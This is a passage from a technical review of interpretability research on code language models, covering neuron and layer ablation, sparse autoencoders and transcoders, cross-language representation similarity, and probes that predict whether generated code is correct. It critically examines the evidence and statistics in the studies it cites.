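An internal analysis identified the neurons, but the evidence that they matter is a benchmark score, which has the usual limits. A Go program that doesn't compile fails all its tests, whether the model has lost the algorithm or just one piece of Go's syntax. If switching off some neurons makes 2% of tokens wrong, and any wrong token ruins the program, only 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of 100-token functions will work. So pass@3 can collapse even if the model still predicts almost every token correctly.

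Reading the programs that fail after neurons are switched off would help show what the model has lost. Tang and colleagues give an example in which LLaMA-2, with its Simplified Chinese neurons switched off, mixes Traditional Chinese characters with English but still answers a question about climbing Mount Everest. A model without its Go neurons might similarly write correct algorithms in the syntax of another programming language. To check, researchers could count how many programs compile, identify the language each is written in, and compare the loss on ordinary words with the loss on Go's keywords and operators.

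The same uncertainty applies to the neurons that Yin and colleagues call language-agnostic. Zeroing 12,087 of them reduced the scores to 0.00 in all five languages, while zeroing a random group left scores of 7.95 to 21.34. The team takes this as confirmation that these neurons encode universal programming constructs. But the neurons might be just as necessary for English prose, and so not specific to programming. Measuring the model's loss on English text with these neurons off would test this.

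### Java with and without C#

Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to ten programming languages, plus HTML and English, using up to 50,000 files or articles for each. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B and considered only feed-forward neurons. To make the languages comparable, they selected the same number of neurons for each, starting at about 400. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

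In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off a language's neurons usually raised perplexity more for that language than for others, so LAPE worked better here than in the test by Yin and colleagues. The exceptions were Java and C#, whose neurons affected other languages nearly as much. The team concludes that identifying neurons specific to these two languages is not feasible. Java and C# programs also had the hidden states most similar to those of equivalent programs in other languages.

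This seems to contradict the PLS results, in which switching off 1,008 neurons lowered Java performance by 22 points and had little effect on the other four languages. However, those four do not include C#, the language most like Java, so a neuron used for both Java and C# would look specific to Java. A study can only show that a neuron is specific relative to the languages it tests, so it should include the closest relatives of each language it makes claims about. The two studies also differ in how they define and score neurons and in what they measure, and any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement.

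In CodeLlama-7B, the method found clearly effective neurons only for English. Switching off more than 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed other languages more than the targeted one. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama's neurons are highly shared because its later training concentrated on code. That is plausible, but they tested only two models, which differ in many other ways. Neurons exclusive to a single language, where they existed, were mostly in the last three layers, close to where the model selects a token in that language's syntax.

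### Neurons for malicious code

In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to a model's judgement of whether a program is malicious. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless packages from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. Amplifying the neurons that supported detection and suppressing those that opposed it could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse made the models give the same answer for nearly every package. The size and consistency of these effects depended heavily on the model.

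This experiment measures the model's own answer, and the team changed activations in both directions, which is stronger evidence than only zeroing them. But the collapse to one answer is ambiguous, because neurons that simply push the model towards "malicious" or towards "yes" would also cause it without containing any information about the package. Asking whether each package is safe, which swaps the correct answers, would separate the two explanations, as would checking whether the same neurons control the answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

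A study of smart contracts, programs that manage digital assets on a blockchain, has better controls but a weaker outcome. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ContractLens*, combined three quantities into a neuron's score:

score = |difference in activation × probe weight| × r

The difference is the neuron's mean activation on malicious contracts minus its mean on harmless ones. The ratio r compares the change in activation from deleting the malicious code with the change from harmless edits, such as renaming variables. A neuron that responds to names or formatting gets a low r. This is a good use of matched programs, and neither LAPE nor PLS includes a similar check.

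The team then masked the selected neurons, an equal number of random neurons from the same layers, and an equal number with similar activation sizes. The table shows how accurately a probe on the remaining activations identified malicious contracts.

| Masked neurons | CodeGemma-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.54% | 91.52% |
| Random | 85.58% | 91.52% |
| Similar activation size | 85.54% | 91.27% |
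| Selected | 81.05% | 83.04% |

The controls rule out the number of neurons and the size of their activations as explanations for the fall. But a fall was likely because the neurons were selected partly by their weight in a probe. In Qwen3-8B, the probe also ranked contracts almost as well after masking, with the chance that it scored a malicious contract above a harmless one going from 95.02% to 94.17%. This would happen if masking shifted all the scores in one direction, so that the old cut-off no longer fitted, but destroyed little of the information. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses these neurons when asked about a contract.

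### Many neurons for one fact, many facts in one neuron

Miao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the selected neurons alone and on equally many random neurons from the same layers, this time over 30 random draws. Classifiers using the selected neurons ranked contracts correctly 94.4% to 96.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 88.0% to 93.1% for those using random neurons. Excluding the selected neurons from the random draws made little difference. These results suggest redundancy more than concentration, since almost any sample of neurons from those layers contains most of the information. Miao and colleagues instead conclude that the knowledge is concentrated in the neurons they selected.

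Switching off ten neurons may change nothing even if they matter in normal use, because other neurons can take over, just as one attention head can take over from another. Researchers can therefore switch off larger and larger groups and plot the loss in performance against group size, doing the same with random groups of the same sizes for comparison. If performance drops suddenly for the chosen neurons, well before the random groups have much effect, that is better evidence of a shared function than a result at a single size.

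Conversely, one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for Python syntax, academic citations, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many features. Yin and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a benchmark of programming problems would never reveal that a "Python neuron" also matters for Korean.

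How mixed a neuron looks depends on which of its activations one examines. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested how easily one could tell texts that activate a given neuron from other texts. When the texts came from the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as features from the specially trained networks described below. When they came from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. LAPE counts every activation above zero, so it includes ambiguous cases as well as the clearest ones.

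### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder replaces neurons with features that it learns from the model's activations. It takes an activation vector x, such as a hidden state, and computes

features: z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

reconstruction: x̂ = W₂z + b₂

There are many more features than numbers in x, eight times as many in the autoencoders that Tahimic and Cheng used. The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises

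‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero features)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from only a few features. The hope is that each feature then stands for one thing. The code model's own weights don't change during this training.

A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder but predicts the output of a feed-forward part from that part's input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). It therefore gives another description of a step in the computation, whereas an autoencoder does this for a vector.

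These features may not be better units than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the models they were trained on. Many features, though a minority, closely matched a single neuron, both in the pattern they respond to and in the vector they add to the output. These features fired so often that they made up about half of all feature activity in late layers.

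Features that don't match a neuron may depend partly on chance. The team trained transcoders with 32,000 features on the same layer from different random starting points. About 9,800 features had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. Most of the remaining features did not reappear, so an explanation based on one of them may no longer apply if the transcoder is retrained.

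Transcoders do have a clear advantage over neurons for specific combinations of words. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. This could matter for code, where `is not` and `not in` have exact meanings, but the comparison used general text and would have to be repeated on programs.

### When a feature's label does not match its effect

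Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the label describes what the feature responds to, through W₁. The feature's effect on the model depends on the vector it adds, through W₂, and on how later layers respond. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore distinguishes features that are sensitive to the input from features that affect the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite its finding that one feature rarely does both well.

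Tahimic and Cheng's study shows the problem for code. They had Gemma-2-2B, a small general model, solve problems from MBPP, a set of 1,000 basic Python tasks, and looked for features whose activity at the end of the prompt predicted whether the program would be right or wrong. One feature predicted wrong programs with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, for an F1 of 0.821. Although the feature flagged nearly every program, they call this result reliable error detection. If about 70% of the programs were wrong, which fits these figures, flagging every program would also give an F1 of 0.82. The feature also ranked programs poorly, scoring about 0.6 where guessing gives 0.5.

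They chose a different feature for steering, one that was active more often before correct programs. Adding its direction to the hidden state fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. At those rates, steering on 700 wrong programs and 300 right ones would fix about 28 and break about 44.

Removing this direction from everything the model writes into the residual stream broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. Tahimic and Cheng reasonably conclude that the feature is necessary for generating code, but that differs from the label "correctness". Without the direction, the model wrote comments or nothing, and adding it mainly raised the scores of spaces, tabs and comment marks. A feature that helps the model start writing code in the right format would have the same effects. The control was also a single feature, from layer 1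 instead of layer 16, so it has the same weakness as a single random group of neurons.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the effect of a feature can also change with the strength of the steering. In Qwen3-1.7B, the texts that most strongly activated one feature suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement by the model that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. If the label was right, strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at a moderate strength the model sometimes spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at double that strength the disclaimers disappeared. A test at only one strength could therefore have supported any of several labels, depending on the strength chosen.

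Their study also shows redundancy among features. Suppressing any one of three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together replaced ingredients or tools with placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team pushed the hidden states equally far in 50 random directions. Testing 50 directions rather than one makes an unlucky choice of direction a much less plausible explanation for the difference.

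Researchers still disagree about whether such features steer models better than simpler methods. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a benchmark in which simple baselines did better, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can beat such baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that steering the same feature can have different effects in different contexts. A feature that raises the score of `in` after `for x` might therefore do something else inside a comment, so anyone who labels it a "Python loop feature" should test it in both places.

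## Removing layers and comparing them

Unlike neurons, layers are few enough that a researcher can remove each one in turn and rerun a benchmark. Interpreting the scores is harder, because they depend on what replaces the layer and on how its removal affects the remaining layers.

### What to put in a layer's place

A layer's attention and feed-forward parts together add an update, u, to each token's hidden state. To ablate the layer, a researcher runs the model normally up to that layer, replaces u for every token, and runs the later layers on the result.

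| Method | Replacement for u |
|---|---|
| Skipping or zeroing | zero |
| Mean ablation | the average update over many programs |
| Resample ablation | the update from another program, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | the update from a matched program |
| Optimal ablation | the fixed vector that harms the predictions least |

Skipping a layer and zeroing its update are the same operation, because adding zero leaves the hidden state unchanged. Setting the hidden state itself to zero is far more destructive, because it also erases the updates from all earlier layers. Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching.

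Suppose that, in every program, a layer adds about 51 along some direction if the token is inside a loop and about 49 if it is outside. In training, later layers received only values near 49 or 51. Zeroing the update gives them 0, and they may then fail for reasons unrelated to loops. Mean ablation gives them 50, which is close to normal and removes only the information about the loop. Resampling gives them 49 or 51, which are both normal values, but often the wrong one for this token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that zero is arbitrary and need not be neutral for the model.

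Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward part of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, while it completed sentences with a person's name. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal fixed vector did 11.1% as much damage as using zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. None of these replacements contains information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing. On that reasoning, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component was due to spoofing.

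The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal vector. These results are for single components of a small model, so whole layers of a code model may behave differently. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zeroing more disruptive. A reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the others output zero instead of their mean.

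Mean ablation is a reasonable default, but it needs a carefully chosen set of programs to average over. Averaging over Python programs preserves whatever the layer adds to all Python code, while averaging over five languages removes part of that, so the two can give different results for the same layer.

### Why removing a layer may cost little

Removing a layer changes the input to every later layer, and some of the resulting changes in those layers can offset the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind as it completed 1,209 factual statements. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred token, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution,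 even though the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

Later layers partly compensated for a removed layer in two ways. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing parts can't explain the compensation.

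Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and they doubted that it had a single explanation.

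Part of it involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the output scores, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a component often makes the hidden state smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If r is the size before removal divided by the size after, and no other component reacts, the score changes by

(r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct contribution

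Suppose the original score is 10, the lost contribution is 0.5 and r = 1.02. The score then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. With r = 1.06, the score rises slightly. For one head in a small Pythia model, r exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head contributed most after resampling, and on all of them after zeroing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

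*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most of the rest isn't a reaction to damage either. Suppose a layer raises the score of `s` by 5, and a later neuron always cancels 40% of whatever that layer adds, leaving a net effect of 3. Removing the layer also removes the cancellation, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The difference of 2 looks like repair, but the neuron still cancels 40% of what the layer adds, which is now zero.

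To test this, they changed the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. Four models judged whether statements were true, and the team moved one or two important neurons from their normal value (λ = 1), through the midpoint between a true and a false statement (λ = 0), to the value from the opposite statement (λ = −1). A neuron that switches on only after damage should stay level and then jump. A neuron with a fixed response should follow a straight line:

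contribution = baseline + γλ

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against sudden switching in these units. The number of opposing units doesn't show how common opposition is, because the team had selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The team also attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda do, though the tasks and components differ.

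On both accounts, a layer may contribute a lot in normal use even if removing it lowers the score only slightly.

### Two layers that each seem dispensable

Here is an invented example in which a model passes 60% of a benchmark.

| Layers removed | Pass rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – |
| A | 58% | 2 |
| B | 58% | 2 |
| A and B | 20% | 40 |

If the losses added up, removing both layers would cost 4 points. The other 36 points depend on the combination:

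interaction = loss from both − loss from A − loss from B = 40 − 2 − 2 = 36

If removing either of two layers does little harm but removing both ruins the model, the natural explanation is that either layer can do a job the model needs. Someone who ranked layers by how much performance drops when each is removed alone would put both near the bottom and remove them to save memory.

Alternatively, the model may tolerate the removal of one layer but not two, whatever those layers do. To check, one can remove A together with other layers that also lower the score by about 2 points when removed alone. If removing A and C together lowers the score by about 4 points, A and B probably share a function. If removing any such pair lowers it by about 40, A and B are not special. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so it is practical to measure the loss on existing programs for all of them and run the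 benchmark for a few.

The losses from removing two layers separately can also add up to more than the loss from removing both. If layer A computes something that only layer B uses, removing A, B or both may lower the score by the same 40 points, although the individual losses sum to 80. Chance alone could easily cause a 2-point loss on HumanEval.

Ahmad and colleagues found the first pattern among neurons in three of their models, each of which had two important neurons. At low doses, disturbing both neurons affected later units more than the two separate effects combined, because when only one was disturbed, the other still carried part of the signal.

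### Removing layers from models that write code

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested the resulting models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on school mathematics problems and summarization. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance on code and mathematics, and the depth of those layers varied between models. Most removals hardly affected summarization. Removing a few layers, such as some early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, made little difference to any task.

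A sharp drop in performance after a layer is removed shows that the model needs the layer for the task, but not what the layer represents. Performance may drop because the output becomes repetitive, as it did when the team removed layer 2 of Qwen. But the text was still fluent when they removed layers near the sharpest drops for code in Qwen and Llama. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many more unbalanced parentheses, which suggests a more specific loss.

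Layer 23 may not be specific to parentheses. Removing it could do mild general damage that appears mainly in code, because a single wrong token can ruin a program but not a summary. The team addressed this problem for arithmetic by asking for a single digit, as in (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered accuracy even on these short answers. An equivalent test for code would compare the model's scores for a closing bracket and a plausible alternative at one position.

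The effect of removing more layers depends heavily on the task. The team removed a quarter of the layers and then trained each model on answers from its original version. Llama kept nearly 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write an answer. One of the team's two selection methods removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input. These layers change the hidden state only slightly, but a slight change in the right direction can determine whether the model predicts `s` or `x`. Unlike ablation alone, testing after retraining shows what the remaining layers can learn to do rather than what they did before.

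Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, ablated attention heads and feed-forward parts in ten code models to test whether a few of them determine if a model writes Python or one of three other languages, Rust, C# and PHP. Their score is the probability of tokens that open the other language's syntax minus the probability of tokens that open Python's. They replaced each part's output with its mean, kept the 12 or 40 parts whose replacement lowered the score most, and searched these for a small group that could shift a Python prompt towards the other language. Each group then had to beat 30 random groups of the same size.

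Across the 15 combinations of five base models and three languages, one group passed when the search started from 12 parts and six passed when it started from 40. Only one combination passed both times. The example of layers A and B suggests that this may be because ranking parts by their individual losses puts interchangeable ones low on the list, where a longer list can include them. But the search also chose the groups for their effect on the prompts, and the 64 pairs of prompts came from four templates. Testing the groups on new prompts would be a stricter check.

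The prompts also limit what the study shows about a preference for Python. Each prompt names the language just before the position the team scored, so the score mostly measures whether the model follows that label. Without labels, the lean towards Python was much weaker, and three of the 15 combinations leaned towards PHP. On natural code, both language scores were close to zero at the chosen position, so ablation couldn't locate the behaviour by measuring there, and no group passed.

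### The claim about concept layers

Yin and colleagues looked for layers that represent what a program does regardless of how someone wrote it. They did not remove any layers. Instead, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a function to get one vector per layer, then compared the vectors of equivalent functions by cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The team compared functions with copies that had random names, keeping a copy only if it still passed its tests. They also compared solutions to the same HumanEval-X problem in two programming languages.

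Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Yin and colleagues found that their probe for syntax-tree nodes was least accurate within those ranges, at layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen. They call both ranges "concept layers" and conclude that these layers hold a language-independent form of the program's logic, which later layers turn back into syntax.

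The probe result is weak support, because a linear probe can miss information that is still present. The layer where a probe works best or worst also doesn't reliably show where the model uses a property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed each layer's own probe direction in two models that had learned to process balanced brackets. The removal did the most damage in an earlier layer than the one where the probe was most accurate. In a smaller network, the random seed determined whether layer 2 or layer 3 gave the best probe. Ablation reduced above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so a study that tested only the best layer could have found an effect or none, depending on the seed.

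### Similarity needs a comparison

The larger problem is that the cosine similarities were measured only between equivalent programs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that the average similarity between randomly chosen hidden states was 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and at least 0.86 in the other five models it lists in detail. Hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the text, which is called anisotropy. A similarity of 0.97 between a Python function and its Java translation may therefore be no higher than that between two unrelated functions.

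These invented figures show how this could also create a misleading peak in the middle layers.

| Layer | Same function in two languages | Unrelated functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Late | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Raw similarity is highest in the middle, but equivalent functions stand out much more clearly in the late layer. Yin and colleagues could check this by computing the similarity of unrelated HumanEval-X functions at each layer and subtracting it from the similarity of equivalent ones.

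High similarity doesn't show that a layer has discarded information about the language either. In Qwen3-8B, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation between hidden states at the layer Holmström and colleagues examined. Probing showed that the identity of the human language lay largely in the remaining directions, which barely affect cosine similarity. The same may be true of programming languages. In the study of pivot programming languages described earlier, a program's language could be read from almost every layer of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. It may be fair to describe the middle layers as "shared across languages", but "language-agnostic" is too strong.

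Yin and colleagues' clone-detection experiment is better evidence because it includes programs that are not equivalent. They classified two programs as clones (programs that do the same thing) if the similarity of their vectors exceeded a threshold. The best F1 for Llama was 0.823, at layer 9, compared with 0.684 when they asked the model directly. For Qwen, it was about 0.86, at layer 38, compared with 0.768. Both peaks fall inside the layer ranges the team had proposed using other data, which supports the idea that these layers are useful for comparing programs.

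The advantage over prompting is less impressive because the team tuned the threshold on validation data, while the prompted models were base versions not trained to follow instructions. If half of the pairs were clones, calling every pair a clone would give an F1 of 0.667, almost as high as prompting Llama. A comparison with simple overlap of names and tokens would be more informative.

A training experiment gives mixed support for the value of the concept layers. Yin and colleagues trained Llama to summarise Ruby code by training small sets of added weights. Training only the concept layers on Ruby scored 13.09 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference summaries, while training a broader set of layers scored 14.80. Their best method scored 16.15, but it first trained on Python and Java and also adapted all the layers above the concept layers, so its higher score can't be attributed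 to the concept layers alone.

### Matching programs across languages

Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, developed a score for human languages that includes the missing comparison. Take n texts in two languages, and let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between text i in the first language and text j in the second. The score is the share of texts that are closer to their own translation than to any other text:

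MEXA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > max over j ≠ i of {cᵢⱼ, cⱼᵢ}]

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with three functions.

| | Java `total` | Java `maximum` | Java `reverse` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python `total` | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Python `maximum` | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Python `reverse` | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The diagonal values for `total` and `reverse` are the highest in their row and column, but the value for `maximum` is not, because Python's `maximum` is closer to Java's `total` than to Java's `maximum`. So the MEXA score is 2/3, although all three correct pairs have a similarity of at least 0.95. With random similarities, the expected score for n programs is 1/(2n − 1), which is 0.2 here but less than 0.001 for 581 programs.

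Kargaran and colleagues applied this score to 581 short pieces of code, each written in seven programming languages. In both Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B, the score rose through most of the network and averaged about 0.9 just before the last layer. C# was the closest language overall, but the best match for Python and PHP was JavaScript.

These results don't show the peak in layers 8 to 15 that Yin and colleagues found in the same Llama model. The studies used different programs, and Kargaran and colleagues gave later tokens more weight in the average because their representations can draw on more of the program. Still, the difference is what one would expect if raw similarity is high in the middle layers for all programs.

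However, a model could match many of the programs by names alone, which is a simpler explanation for the high scores in late layers than shared logic. The programs came from a website that uses the same variable names in all seven versions and usually the same comments. The obvious next step is to combine the two studies by changing the names in every program before computing MEXA. The set of alternatives should also include near-copies with different behaviour, such as `total` with `+` changed to `-`. A layer that represents what the code does should place Python's `total` closer to a renamed Java `total` than to the altered Python copy.

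### Reading middle layers with the output matrix

The logit lens translates a hidden state into tokens before the model has finished. It applies the final rescaling and output matrix W to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · rescale(hₗ))

Kargaran and colleagues used it while the two models translated code between programming languages. They recorded the ten most likely tokens at each layer and checked them against lists of English words and programming keywords. Both kinds of token had almost no probability in the first half of the network. From about layer 15, their probability rose sharply, at first above that of the correct next token, then declined as the correct token overtook them. For example, when CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, the middle layers gave `range`, `until` and `interval` where Rust needs two dots.

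That example suggests a representation of ranges that isn't tied to either language's syntax. The totals are harder to interpret because an English dictionary has far more entries than a list of keywords, and many keywords are English words. Apart from the language the model was writing, C++ and C# were the programming languages that appeared most often, and they also have some of the longest keyword lists. A comparison with random word lists of the same length and frequency would show how much of these totals is due to chance.

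The lens also depends on earlier layers encoding tokens in the same way as the last one, so its lack of readable output in layers 8 to 15 is not evidence for or against the claim that those layers hold abstract concepts. Holmström and colleagues note that later work has questioned both the technique and the related claim that models process other languages through English.

### What removing the proposed layers would test

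If layers 8 to 15 of Llama hold logic that all five languages share, replacing the update from any one of these layers with its average should do similar damage in every language. More of the programs the model writes should compile but give wrong answers. Removing a late layer should more often break the syntax. Testing both predictions requires comparing the results with those for all the other layers, since removing almost any layer may do some harm. Removing the whole range at once would be too crude because it is a quarter of the network. After Shrestha and colleagues pruned Llama, its score on school mathematics fell from 79.3% to 0.9% before retraining. At that level, differences between kinds of error would disappear.

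Their single-layer results are the closest existing evidence. In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, removing middle layers caused arithmetic mistakes, which fits the idea that those layers compute results. But HumanEval+ is a Python benchmark, so the study can't show whether other languages depend on the same layers.

Replacing an update with one from another program would test the claim more directly. For a Python prompt that ends just before the model states what `total([3, 4])` returns, a researcher could replace the layer 12 update at the last token with the update from a Java version of the same prompt, then with one from a Java program that returns 8. If layer 12 adds the result in a form common to both languages, the first replacement should have little effect and the second should raise the score of 8. An update from another Python program that returns 8 would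 show how large an effect to expect. If that update has no effect either, the result may enter at another layer or later layers may restore the original result, and the researcher would have to replace the updates from several layers together before drawing a conclusion about Java.

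## What internal measurements add to test results

A developer who can run a program's tests doesn't need a probe to find out whether it passes them. An internal method is worth using if it works where tests are missing, takes fewer resources than running them, or makes a model write better code. Where tests are missing, a developer can also rank programs by the probability the model gives them or ask a second model to judge them, and neither requires hidden states.

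### Picking the best of ten programs

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They paired a correct and an incorrect program for the same task, put each program into a prompt with the task, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. They subtracted one state in each pair from the other, which cancels much of what the two prompts share. Then they centred the differences around zero and took their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The order of subtraction has to differ between pairs. If it were always correct minus incorrect, centring would remove the average difference between correct and incorrect programs, the signal they wanted. A new program's score is h·p, where h is its hidden state at the layer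 that did best on validation data and p is the direction.

The first experiment gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a benchmark's reference solution and three programs, written by other models, that had failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that draw on many libraries, the highest-scoring program was the right one 50.3% to 56.3% of the time, depending on the model. Asking the model how confident it was in each program identified the right one 41.1% of the time at best. Choosing the most probable program did so only 4.8% to 6.4% of the time.

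A result near 5% is far below the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The models nearly always gave some wrong program a higher probability than the reference solution, which suggests that the reference solutions have a recognisably different style. A direction that detects this style would score well without representing correctness. Directions fitted on other data also did worse, with accuracy of 25.8% to 47.8% using pairs from MBPP+, an easier benchmark, and 12.2% to 33.0% using tasks that another model had generated.

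A second experiment avoids this shortcut because each model ranked ten of its own programs per problem. The table shows the percentage of 121 HumanEval problems for which the top-ranked program passed the tests. The first column shows the result for a single program sampled at a low temperature, with no ranking. RankEF is a separate ranking model that learns from the results of running many programs.

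| Model | Single program | Random pick | Most probable | Direction from HumanEval | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from invented tasks | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen | 85.1 | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 28.1 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| CodeLlama | 41.3 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| OpenCoder | 78.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 | 75.2 |

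Ranking Qwen's programs with the HumanEval direction did much better than picking one at random, but a single low-temperature program passed just as often and required a tenth as much generation. Only Mistral gained much from generating ten programs and ranking them, and its gain of 6.6 points amounts to 8 problems. For CodeLlama, every ranking did worse than the single program. Qwen's MBPP+ direction did far worse than chance, so it must have ranked many wrong programs first. A user would need labelled programs from the new task to notice this, and labelling them means running tests.

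Ribeiro and Devanbu report average gains over pass@1 of 21.3% on HumanEval and 51.1% on BigCodeBench. But by the same measure, random selection beat pass@1 by 32.5% on BigCodeBench, even though a random first pick did worse than pass@1 for both Qwen and OpenCoder. The averages must therefore include lists of up to five programs, which count as a success if any program passes. When only the top pick counted, the best direction scored 7.1% for Qwen and 8.4% for OpenCoder on BigCodeBench, below their pass@1 scores of 7.4% and 11.4%.

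Running the programs against tests works far better than any of these rankings. For 67.8% of the HumanEval problems, at least one of Mistral's ten programs passed, and someone with the tests could find it every time. Without tests, the main advantage of the direction is that fitting it takes only about four seconds, whereas reproducing RankEF took 162 GPU-hours. The best direction for each model did at least slightly better than RankEF on HumanEval, though few of the study's comparisons were statistically significant.

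### Letting the probe choose layers and tokens

Ranking programs doesn't help a developer who has only one and needs to know whether it is correct. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, trained probes to predict this. They first found that the best place to probe depends on the model. For DeepSeek Coder it was the last token of the whole output, and for Code Llama it was the last token of the code itself, before any closing explanation.

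Their tool, AutoProbe, therefore takes hidden states from several layers at four positions, the first and last tokens of the output and of the code. It learns a vector w and gives each hidden state the weight

αᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·hⱼ)

It then combines the weighted states and passes the result to a small classifier. On one model, these weights raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.76. Using the four positions worked better than using every token, and sampling every fifth layer worked about as well as using all layers. A plain logistic regression did as well as a classifier with two hidden layers. The test set for these comparisons had only about 50 tasks, with ten programs each, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

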